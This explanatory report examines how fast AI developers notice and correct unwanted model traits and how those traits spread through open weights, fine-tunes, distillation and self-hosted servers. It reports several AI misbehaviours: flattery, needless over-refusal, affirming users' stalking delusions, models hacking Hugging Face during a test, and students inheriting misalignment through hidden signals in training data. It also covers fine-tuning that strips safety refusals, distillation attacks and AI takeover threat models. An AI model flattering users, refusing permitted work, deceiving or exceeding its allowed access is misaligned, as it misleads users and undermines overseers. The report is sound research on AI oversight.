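A correction takes longer when there is no good earlier version to restore. In its January 2026 notice about GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests unnecessarily and could be "overly cautious or preachy", and promised updates soon. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the release of GPT-5.3 Instant, a model with fewer needless caveats and dead ends, to 3 March, 33 days after the acknowledgement. Users must have noticed the problem before OpenAI wrote about it. The release notes credit user feedback for the changes and say such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks".

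The table separates the steps as far as the companies' accounts allow.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | About 3 days | Less than a day for the prompt change, about a day for the rollback | About 24 hours for the rollback |
| Grok posts hate speech, July 2025 | Overnight | Several hours | Immediate, by switching Grok off on X |
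| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 to February 2026 | No fault to notice | About 6 months, including the reversal | 15 days from the final announcement |
| ChatGPT is too cautious and preachy, early 2026 | Not published | Not published | At most 33 days from public acknowledgement to a new model |

In the two emergencies, noticing the fault took longer than applying the first remedy. OpenAI's record looks worse if measured from the expert testers' remarks, which were a sign of trouble before the launch. By that measure, the delay came from deciding how much weight to give the testers' impressions against favourable numbers. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Both measures are meant to catch problems before release, which OpenAI failed to do in April.

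These few cases probably make developers look faster than they are, because companies publish hour-by-hour accounts of failures that the public has already seen. Faults that nobody has noticed are still uncorrected, and these cases leave out the time they have lasted so far.

### Changes too gradual to notice

The April update had a release date, so people could compare ChatGPT before and after it, which isn't possible for a trait that becomes slightly more common each month. The best evidence about gradual change in a served model comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

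The study looks for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because they can rarely tell from a transcript what happened to the user afterwards. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. In others, it wrote romantic messages, complete with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send the messages unchanged. A few users later said they regretted it.

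To measure how common this was, the researchers had other Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings fell within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. The models found severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

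Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so to study change over time the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company stores for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

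The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months instead of jumping on the release date, so the new models cannot fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain it either. Conversations about risky subjects did become more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so that fewer people left ratings to complain about errors and troubling conversations made up a larger share of those rated. In that case, the measured rate could rise even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

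The study was published about seven months after the sharp increase and more than a year after the start of its data. Anthropic's staff may have seen the trend earlier, so these figures measure the delay until the public learned of it. Even with the company's own data, the researchers could not tell whether the model or its users had changed. Without knowing that, a developer cannot tell which version to restore, or whether restoring one would help.

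Users were unlikely to report the problem. Conversations with disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and this was true of all three forms. Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, but fell well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to its training signals in April 2025. A developer that relied on these ratings to find this fault would see favorable results.

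Training on users' preferences does not necessarily make the pattern worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. They then selected among the answers with a preference model, which developers train to predict people's preferences and use to score answers during training. Selecting more strongly with a standard preference model barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. On these prompts, such training therefore seems to do little to encourage the behaviour, but it does not remove it either.

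The rise in the Claude data may have come from the users, so the data do not establish that a harmful trait persisted while Anthropic could have removed it. They do show how such a trait could go unnoticed for a long time when the behaviour is rare, people like it, and the company has deleted most of the older conversations needed for comparison.

Testing each release only against the one before it would not catch gradual drift. Suppose a company approves any release that raises the rate of troubling conversations by no more than 10 per cent, and each release raises it by 5 per cent. Every release passes, and after ten releases the rate is 63 per cent higher than at the start. At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, that would take about two years. The company could catch the drift much earlier by keeping a fixed set of test conversations and comparing each new model with one from several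 releases ago.

Long delays also occur before a model reaches the public. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

### One developer slowing down alone

If noticing a fault can take months, a developer might gain time by building new models more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

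On 30 November Anthropic announced its own first steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It said it had delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to work that included alignment, and that Anthropic's existing models remain available. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The corrections at OpenAI and xAI, by contrast, came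 after a fault had reached users.

The six-week delay seems to do little to hold back dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates from its model that the delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues, so much of the progress it would have made in those six weeks still happens.

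The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects that applying it throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the lower end of what Amodei proposes as a legal requirement. They explain that waiting causes so little delay because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates rest on the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation.

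These estimates bear on whether one company can give everyone more time by slowing itself down. They don't measure how much safer the next Claude model will be. Anthropic gave six weeks of work on security and alignment as its reason for the delay, and that work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, if the leading company stopped altogether, a US rival would probably reach the same capabilities within months.

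Measures that bind several companies could gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor verify the disclosures, and that companies shift computing power from capabilities research to uses such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They expect that delay to be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

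Amodei regards a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

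## How much AI use runs on weights that cannot be recalled?

The reach of central control depends on how much AI use runs on published weights. The most detailed figures come from routing services, which give software developers access to many companies' models through one interface. These services measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

### What the routing services count

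OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31 per cent of tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the open-weight share on AI Gateway, a similar service run by the web hosting company Vercel, rose from 13 per cent in April 2026 to 56 per cent in August. heise online (2026) reported that it had passed 70 per cent by October.

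Most spending still goes to closed models, which developers offer only as a hosted service. These models account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, and in August they accounted for 86 per cent on Vercel's gateway.

Open models cost much less per token than closed ones, and agents use a huge number of tokens because they typically resend their earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79 per cent of tokens but only 21 per cent of requests. A model's share of tokens therefore depends heavily on whether agents use it for long, repetitive work.

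Open models have a smaller share when measured by customers instead of tokens. In June, open models processed 29 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but only about one in eight enterprise customers used one in production, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In mid-November, Claude and GPT models, all closed, held five of the top six places in Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* by share of teams using them. The number of people using a model matters more than the number of tokens for a trait like flattery, which does its harm in conversation. Tokens are probably the better guide, though still a rough one, for traits that affect what agents do.

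A high open share also doesn't mean the developer has lost control of the running copies. To calculate the open share for its July and August reports, Vercel counted only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which serve their own open models. These companies could change the version on their own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A customer who disliked the change could take the old weights to another host, which a GPT-4o user could not do. On OpenRouter, several hosts often compete to serve the same model, so the original developer controls less of the use.

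Use of open models can be very concentrated too. In one week in early December, one version of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 77.8 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. That was more than half of the total for the ten most used models, and about eight times as much as Claude Opus 5.5, the most used closed model. A fault in that version would affect a lot of work at once, but DeepSeek and a few hosts could correct the fault for much of that work if they chose to.

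### The rest of the market

Neither service covers ChatGPT, the large laboratories' other apps, or the models these laboratories sell directly to businesses. Revenue gives a rough idea of how much usage is missing. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated OpenRouter's annualised revenue in July 2026 at $140 million. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* puts OpenRouter's fee at roughly 5 per cent of what customers spend on tokens. Together these figures suggest that customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through the platform, on open and closed models combined. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue in August at more than $65 billion. Total spending through OpenRouter was therefore about 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue alone.

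OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to choose open models. Sacra describes the service as suited to developers who want the cheapest useful model from a very large selection, which a ChatGPT subscription doesn't offer.

But the routing services also miss a lot of open-model use. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on versions those customers have customised. OpenRouter's entire traffic in late November was about 36 trillion tokens a day. Companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines need not report their usage to anyone.

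Lambert calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise", and there is no sound figure for the whole market. Most of the money clearly goes to served models. The open share of all tokens is probably well below OpenRouter's 78 per cent, but it could be many times larger than the open share of revenue because open tokens are cheap.

Surveys can reach developers who use neither routing service. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tools for running them. Many developers can therefore run an open model, and restricting AI use to served models would take away an option that most of them already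 have.

### Estimating the selection advantage

The arithmetic for two competing variants also works for open and closed models as groups. On OpenRouter, the odds of a token going to an open model were 0.31/0.69, or 0.45, in the first week. They were 0.78/0.22, or 3.55, in the last week, 51 weeks later. The slope between them is the selection advantage:

s = ln(3.55/0.45)/51 ≈ 0.04 per week

At that rate the odds double about every 17 weeks. The same calculation gives very different results for other comparisons on the two platforms.

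| Comparison | Change | Period | s per week | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open against closed models, OpenRouter | 31% to 78% of tokens | 51 weeks | 0.04 | 17 weeks |
| Open against closed models, Vercel | 13% to 56% of tokens | April to August | 0.12 | 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek against all other developers, Vercel | Under 1% to 25% of tokens | April to July | At least 0.27 | Under 3 weeks |
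| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 against V4.1 Flash, OpenRouter | Odds multiplied by 3.8 | 30 days | 0.31 | 2 weeks |

The Vercel estimate for open models is probably too high, because Google's traffic surged in April and pushed everyone else's share down. The DeepSeek shares come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The last row compares what seem to be an older and a newer version of the same model. Over thirty days, use of the newer version rose 141 per cent while use of the older one fell 37 per cent. In the most recent week, the slope was negative because the newer version lost 28 per cent of its traffic and the older one lost 3 per cent. Estimates from such short periods are very noisy.

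Even so, a single successful model or developer gained about seven times as fast as open models as a group did on OpenRouter. Both DeepSeek rows describe winners picked with hindsight, so a typical new model's advantage must be smaller. But they show that an advantage of 0.3 per week, which might have seemed extreme, does occur.

The estimates measure preference for whole products, each of which has many traits. DeepSeek's cheapest model cost a sixteenth of the average price per token on Vercel's gateway in July, which was reason enough to choose it. Its other habits, good or bad, spread with it. Geneticists use the term hitchhiking for a gene that becomes common because it sits next to a useful one. An unwanted trait in a very cheap model could spread at 0.3 per week even if no customer liked the trait or knew about it. A developer of open weights can likewise spread a repair quickly by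 including it in a version that customers want for other reasons.

Vercel's data on token prices make it possible to separate the two terms of the Price equation. The average price per token on its gateway fell 13.6 per cent in July. Vercel calculates that the average would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models, so selection among models caused nearly all of the fall. In June the two terms had cancelled out. Customers moved towards cheap open models, but the price per token of the most advanced closed models rose about 12 per cent, so the average did not change.

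Another weakness of the OpenRouter estimate is that the platform grew so much, handling 25 times as many tokens as in the year before. Between the two weeks used for the estimate, use of closed models rose about fifteenfold, while use of open models rose more than a hundredfold. Most of the new work went to open models, and much of it may have come from new customers who never had to switch.

A change in the kind of work could produce the whole increase in open models' share without anyone switching models. Agents sent 19 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent in November 2026. Suppose open models had always handled 90 per cent of agents' tokens and 20 per cent of everyone else's. Their overall share would then have risen from 33 to 75 per cent, close to what OpenRouter observed, with an s of zero within each group.

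Some of the rise must reflect the growth of agents, but the people running them also seem to have moved to cheaper models. In early January, agents' tokens cost an average of $1.00 per million, compared with $0.82 for people's. By the week of 9 November, agents' tokens cost $0.12 and people's cost $0.41. OpenRouter also says that only a few laboratories had models that worked well as agents in the first two months of 2026, and that open models became good enough later.

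This evidence bears on how much AI use corrections cannot reach, but it doesn't measure whether users favour flattering, deceptive or power-seeking models. The open share is growing on both platforms, so a harmful trait could persist in more of AI use even if users have no preference for it.

### Abilities that only served models have

Closed models still reach each new level of ability first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that from January to May 2026 the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall capability. It had earlier put the lag at three months. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using a different measure, from the evaluation organisation METR. This measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Closed models could handle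 tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. Mozilla estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Epoch's estimates do not show the lag shrinking.

The lag is longer for some dangerous abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Test scores may also overstate open models' abilities. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) contends that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

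These averages measure how long ago some closed model had the same score, which can hide a large difference in ability today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Mozilla reports that by September the best open model trailed the best closed model by only three points.

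During the lag, whoever controls the served models can withdraw an ability completely, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. Within four days of its release on 9 June 2026, customers on Vercel's gateway were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Anthropic's established model, Opus 4.8. A US export-control directive covering Fable 5 took effect on 12 June. Anthropic suspended access, and the model stayed offline until 1 July.

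Four months is longer than the five days OpenAI took to undo its flattering update, but shorter than the seven months between the sharp rise in troubling Claude conversations and the study that reported it. Over four months, a selective advantage of 0.04 per week only doubles a variant's odds, whereas 0.4 per week multiplies them by about a thousand. A slow-spreading fault in a new ability would therefore still be rare when open models caught up, but a fast-spreading one could already be widespread.

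The lag applies to abilities, but an unwanted trait may not require advanced ability. For example, an open model from two years ago can flatter its users. Central control of the newest models therefore delays new kinds of harm, such as better hacking, much more than it delays unwanted traits that any model can have.

### How quickly users change models

If users abandon old models quickly, a fault in one version can disappear without a recall. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life on Vercel's gateway is six weeks and that most traffic there runs on models less than two months old. If a model's share of traffic kept halving every six weeks, about 5 per cent of that share would remain after half a year.

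Turnover looks somewhat slower in Vercel's July figures. Models added to the gateway in the previous six months handled 81 per cent of that month's tokens, and older models handled the other 19 per cent. If the older models' share fell at a constant rate, its half-life was about eleven weeks. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix. *The AI Colander*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), reports that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40 per cent of their customers after five months, and that the average frontier model holds the lead for 41 days.

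Customers can adopt new models even faster than they abandon old ones. Kitson reports that Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe AI, reached 10 per cent of the gateway's paying teams within 18 hours of its launch. GLM 5.2 accounted for 76 per cent of its model family's June tokens after barely two weeks.

Fast turnover helps only if the next model lacks the fault. If developers pass a trait from each version to the next, users can change models every six weeks and still get models with that trait. Fast turnover also gives selection more generations in the same time. If each generation lasted six weeks, the 50 generations in Lo and Zhao's example would take less than six years instead of twelve and a half.

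A new model may also account for a large share of use while use of the old one barely falls. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and it soon processed 82 per cent of all Kimi tokens, but Vercel found that use of the older Kimi models had fallen only slightly. Nearly all of K3's traffic was new. If the older models had contained a fault, K3's release would have greatly reduced the share of Kimi use affected by it, but only slightly reduced the amount.

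Turnover on a routing service is probably close to the fastest anywhere, since changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. *State of AI Engineering* (2026) covers a different group, users of Datadog's software for monitoring computer systems. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined from March 2026, though the model was almost two years old and OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT the month before. OpenAI could end the remaining use by switching off API access. A company that runs downloaded weights has to install and test every new version itself, and 24 per cent of the developers in Mozilla's survey named maintenance and updates as a challenge.

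## What happens to a model's traits once others can copy and retrain it?

People who download a model can retrain it, compress it or combine it with another, then publish the result for others to alter. Much of this happens on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, where uploaders can declare which model theirs came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these declarations to draw family trees of models and track what changes between parent and child.

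### Family trees on Hugging Face

The three researchers collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then in the library. A model's metadata is a short structured record of details such as its licence, languages and task. A model's declared link to its parent can be one of four kinds: a fine-tune (a retrained version), a quantisation (a compressed copy that needs less memory), an adapter (a small add-on trained for an existing model) or a merge (a combination of the weights of two or more models).

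One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members. Of the base model's 18 children, 13 are quantisations and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have descendants, but these make the tree five generations deep. Many trees are broad and shallow, though some lineages reach nearly 40 generations.

The researchers measured how alike models were by treating their metadata as a stand-in for DNA. They turned each record into a list of terms, gave more weight to terms that are rare in the library, and scored the overlap between two lists from 0 to 1. They compared only models linked by fine-tuning. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more like each other than like the parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect, because each sibling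 would differ from the parent in its own way. So people who retrain a model seem to change it in similar directions. Their tools may account for some of this, since fine-tuning packages appear to generate part of the documentation automatically.

The licence differed between a parent model and its derivative in 15 per cent of 320,065 cases, and the task differed in 23 per cent. For most pairs of labels, models changed mainly from one label to the other, and less often back. Derivatives list fewer languages than their parents and drift towards English. Their model cards, the pages that describe a model to users, are about half as long as their parents', and about 30 per cent contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Anyone tracing a fault through a family of models therefore has less documentation for the later ones.

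Laufer and colleagues attribute these drifts to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. In the Price equation, though, the drifts belong to the transmission term. They did not measure whether selection also favours models with English labels or permissive licences.

### Licences as a test case

A developer who releases a model under a licence expects its terms to hold for later copies. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Yet when derivatives of Gemma models change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences with no such provisions.

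Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern across the library. They arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of change. Mostly commercial and restrictive licences came first, followed mostly by permissive licences and copyleft ones, which require derivatives to stay equally open. This order fitted 84 per cent of all changes, whereas an order imposed on random changes would fit about half. They conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the threat of legal enforcement. But the result could be much the same if people were careless and picked the licence they always use.

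Most copies keep their parent's licence. But if 15 per cent of copies changed the licence at every step and nobody restored the original, only 44 per cent of models would still have it after five steps, and almost none after 40.

The losses are larger when models are built into finished software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models to about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application, permissive terms replaced restrictive ones. The table shows how often each type of licence stayed the same.

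| Licence type | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (derivatives keep the same terms) | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Written for AI models, with limits on use | Not given | 0.4% |

The last figure overstates the number of violations, because developers may license their application's own code differently as long as they include the model's terms. Still, Jewitt and colleagues' software could resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts in applications by suggesting a compatible licence, so most developers could have complied without giving up the model.

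If a developer's licence required users to install corrections, that clause would probably disappear from many copies too. But a licence governs people, so a copy can lose it without any change in the model's behaviour.

### Safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Metadata reveals little about how a model behaves. A derivative whose card lists only English may still answer well in Swahili, and one that keeps all its parent's labels may have stopped refusing dangerous requests. The recorded family links can also be wrong. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that model libraries often lack an effective way to check claims of descent. Their test compares two models' weights and responses to chosen inputs, so it needs access to both.

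Researchers have to test a model to learn whether a trait survived. They usually send it harmful requests and measure the share it complies with, called the attack success rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) applied this test before and after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. The rate rose from zero to 59.6 per cent in one version of a Llama 3 model and from zero to 85.7 per cent in another. The standard version reached 75.4 per cent. A second dataset and a different model family showed the same trend.

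The models' useful abilities declined far less than their tendency to refuse requests. According to the paper, this suggests that refusal depends on a particularly fragile mechanism near the model's output. A deployer who checks only whether the retrained model does its job could easily miss the loss of refusal.

Ordinary specialised data can also have this effect. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics, code or opinion classification. Mixing harmful examples into the data made the decline in safety worse. The paper treats the problem as forgetting and adapts methods that help models retain old skills while learning new ones.

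These experiments use small models and training chosen to study the problem. Results from published fine-tunes are more varied. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. Safety declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, consistently improved in UltraMedical, and depended on model size in MedGemma. Specialisation therefore need not damage safety, but the paper concludes that preserving it takes deliberate design.

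Nobody can yet extend these results to the whole library. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models but evaluated only 14 models from two lineages, including some of the original models for comparison. The selection deliberately included unsafe versions, so it cannot give the typical rate of decline.

Where safety does decline, copying and retraining alone can make unsafe models common, even if nobody prefers them. A deployer's next round of fine-tuning may also weaken a fix that the developer made by retraining the original model. The experiments measured refusals, so it is unknown whether a fix for flattery would be equally fragile.

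### Traits that pass between families

When a model is fine-tuned from a single parent, its traits stay within one line of descent. A trait then becomes common only if people use or copy that line more, or if the same change arises independently elsewhere. Distillation can also carry traits between families, because a developer can train a model on the answers of a model from another family. The new model then descends from both its base model and its teacher.

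Suppose ten base models have equal shares of use and one of them flatters. With a selection advantage of 0.1 per week, the flattering model would take 22 weeks to reach half of all use. If the developers of four others train their next releases on its answers and pick up the flattery, flattering models account for half of all use as soon as those releases replace the old versions, without any user switching model families. Traits spread this way mainly from leading models, since few developers would train on an obscure model's answers.

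Companies already distil each other's models, with or without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Developers can therefore start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, although they still have to train and release the model that learns from them.

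A model trained on another model's answers can pick up a trait even when those answers seem to have nothing to do with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the number format and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the newly trained copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

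To test a more serious trait, the researchers then retrained GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A student trained only on numbers this teacher generated gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers, some of them recommending murder, about 8 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for the comparison models.

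This hidden transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model or have closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when both start from the same weights, a small enough step of training on the teacher's output generally moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data. In their experiments, students with a different base did not reliably pick up the preference. If a rival distils Claude into its own base model, that model should therefore acquire mainly the traits visible in Claude's answers, such as tone or flattery, which the rival can try to filter out. Filtering is much less reliable when a developer trains a new version of a model on an older version's output.

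The student may also acquire a slightly different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students often became more likely to name a related colour, either as well as the teacher's colour or instead of it. A test only for the teacher's known fault could therefore miss a related fault in the student.

Merging also connects families, by combining models' weights directly, for instance by averaging them. When each model has only one parent, two traits that arose in separate lines can appear in the same model only if one arises again among the other's descendants. A merge can combine them in a single generation, although averaging may weaken both. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. If merging becomes popular, they expect that nearly all models on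 Hugging Face could be connected in one network, and a trait could then spread between families that are now separate.

### Who adopts a corrected version?

No one seems to have published measurements of how many derived or self-hosted copies adopt a developer's corrected weights, or how soon. The closest evidence concerns unsafe model files and the software that runs models.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that security scanners had flagged, many because their files could run hidden code when opened. More than a fifth appeared in public software projects. The flagged models had 419 fine-tuned descendants. One popular model for judging the mood of a text had 24, of which only four had moved to a safer file format. This suggests that a fix that changes only how the file stores the weights reaches about 17 per cent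 of descendants. The figure comes from one family at one date, so it does not show how quickly the four changed.

The best data on self-hosted models come from Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own machine. Some of these machines accept requests from anyone on the internet, often because of how their owners set them up. The Hacker News (2026) reported an investigation that found 175,000 such machines in 130 countries, operating outside the safeguards and monitoring that platforms apply by default. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for these servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded each one's Ollama version.

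For each of five security flaws, the study identified the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end. Only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent had upgraded. Between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared, and many new addresses had arrived, some also running old versions. A server that changed its address while upgrading would count as one departure and one arrival, so the true upgrade rate is probably higher. Servers left open to strangers are also probably worse maintained than most.

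The population improved much faster than individual servers did. The share of servers running a version older than the fix fell from 55 to 24 per cent in seven months for one flaw, and from 61 to 41 per cent in two months for another. By the same calculation as for competing variants, the fixed versions gained on the older ones at about 0.05 and 0.09 per week. But new servers can also make an old flaw more common. For one flaw that was fixed before the study began, the vulnerable share rose from 7.9 to 9.3 per cent, largely because of one version from 2024.

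These rates are well below the 0.3 per week at which the most successful DeepSeek models spread on routing services. A fault moving at that rate would easily spread faster than such a correction. But owners who never change versions don't pick up new faults either, so their inertia slows the spread of unwanted variants as well as repairs. Inertia is most harmful when the version everyone installed already has the fault.

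The models on these servers can last a long time too. Xu and colleagues saw the default versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on 360 of the 362 days in their data. Installing a better model does not necessarily remove the old one. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a report on the 175,000 servers, found that the average number of models on each rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year.

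Software projects show the same tendency. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, examined 323 public projects that use downloaded models. Only 406 of 2,814 new releases changed the models, about a third of the rate for ordinary software libraries. Developers mostly added models for new functions and seldom replaced the ones they had.

A deployer that has fine-tuned a model has to do extra work to adopt a corrected version. Developers of specialised models have to repeat their fine-tuning for every new release of the base, according to *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025). An adapter trained on the old base usually performs much worse on the new one, according to *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025). *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports that published models lack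 the standard version numbers that software libraries use, so a deployer may not realise that a correction exists.

The first of these papers proposes a way to update a fine-tuned model without further training. The method subtracts the old base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and adds the difference to the new base, which approximates the result of fine-tuning the new base. A deployer could use it to transfer its specialisation to a corrected model, provided the difference does not also contain the fault or undo the repair.

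### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service holds the retrained weights and knows which base each customer's model came from, so it does not have to rely on others to declare it. The provider can test the retrained model, withdraw it, or, if it has kept the training data, repeat the customer's fine-tuning on a corrected base. By contrast, the developer of an open model may not know that a derivative exists.

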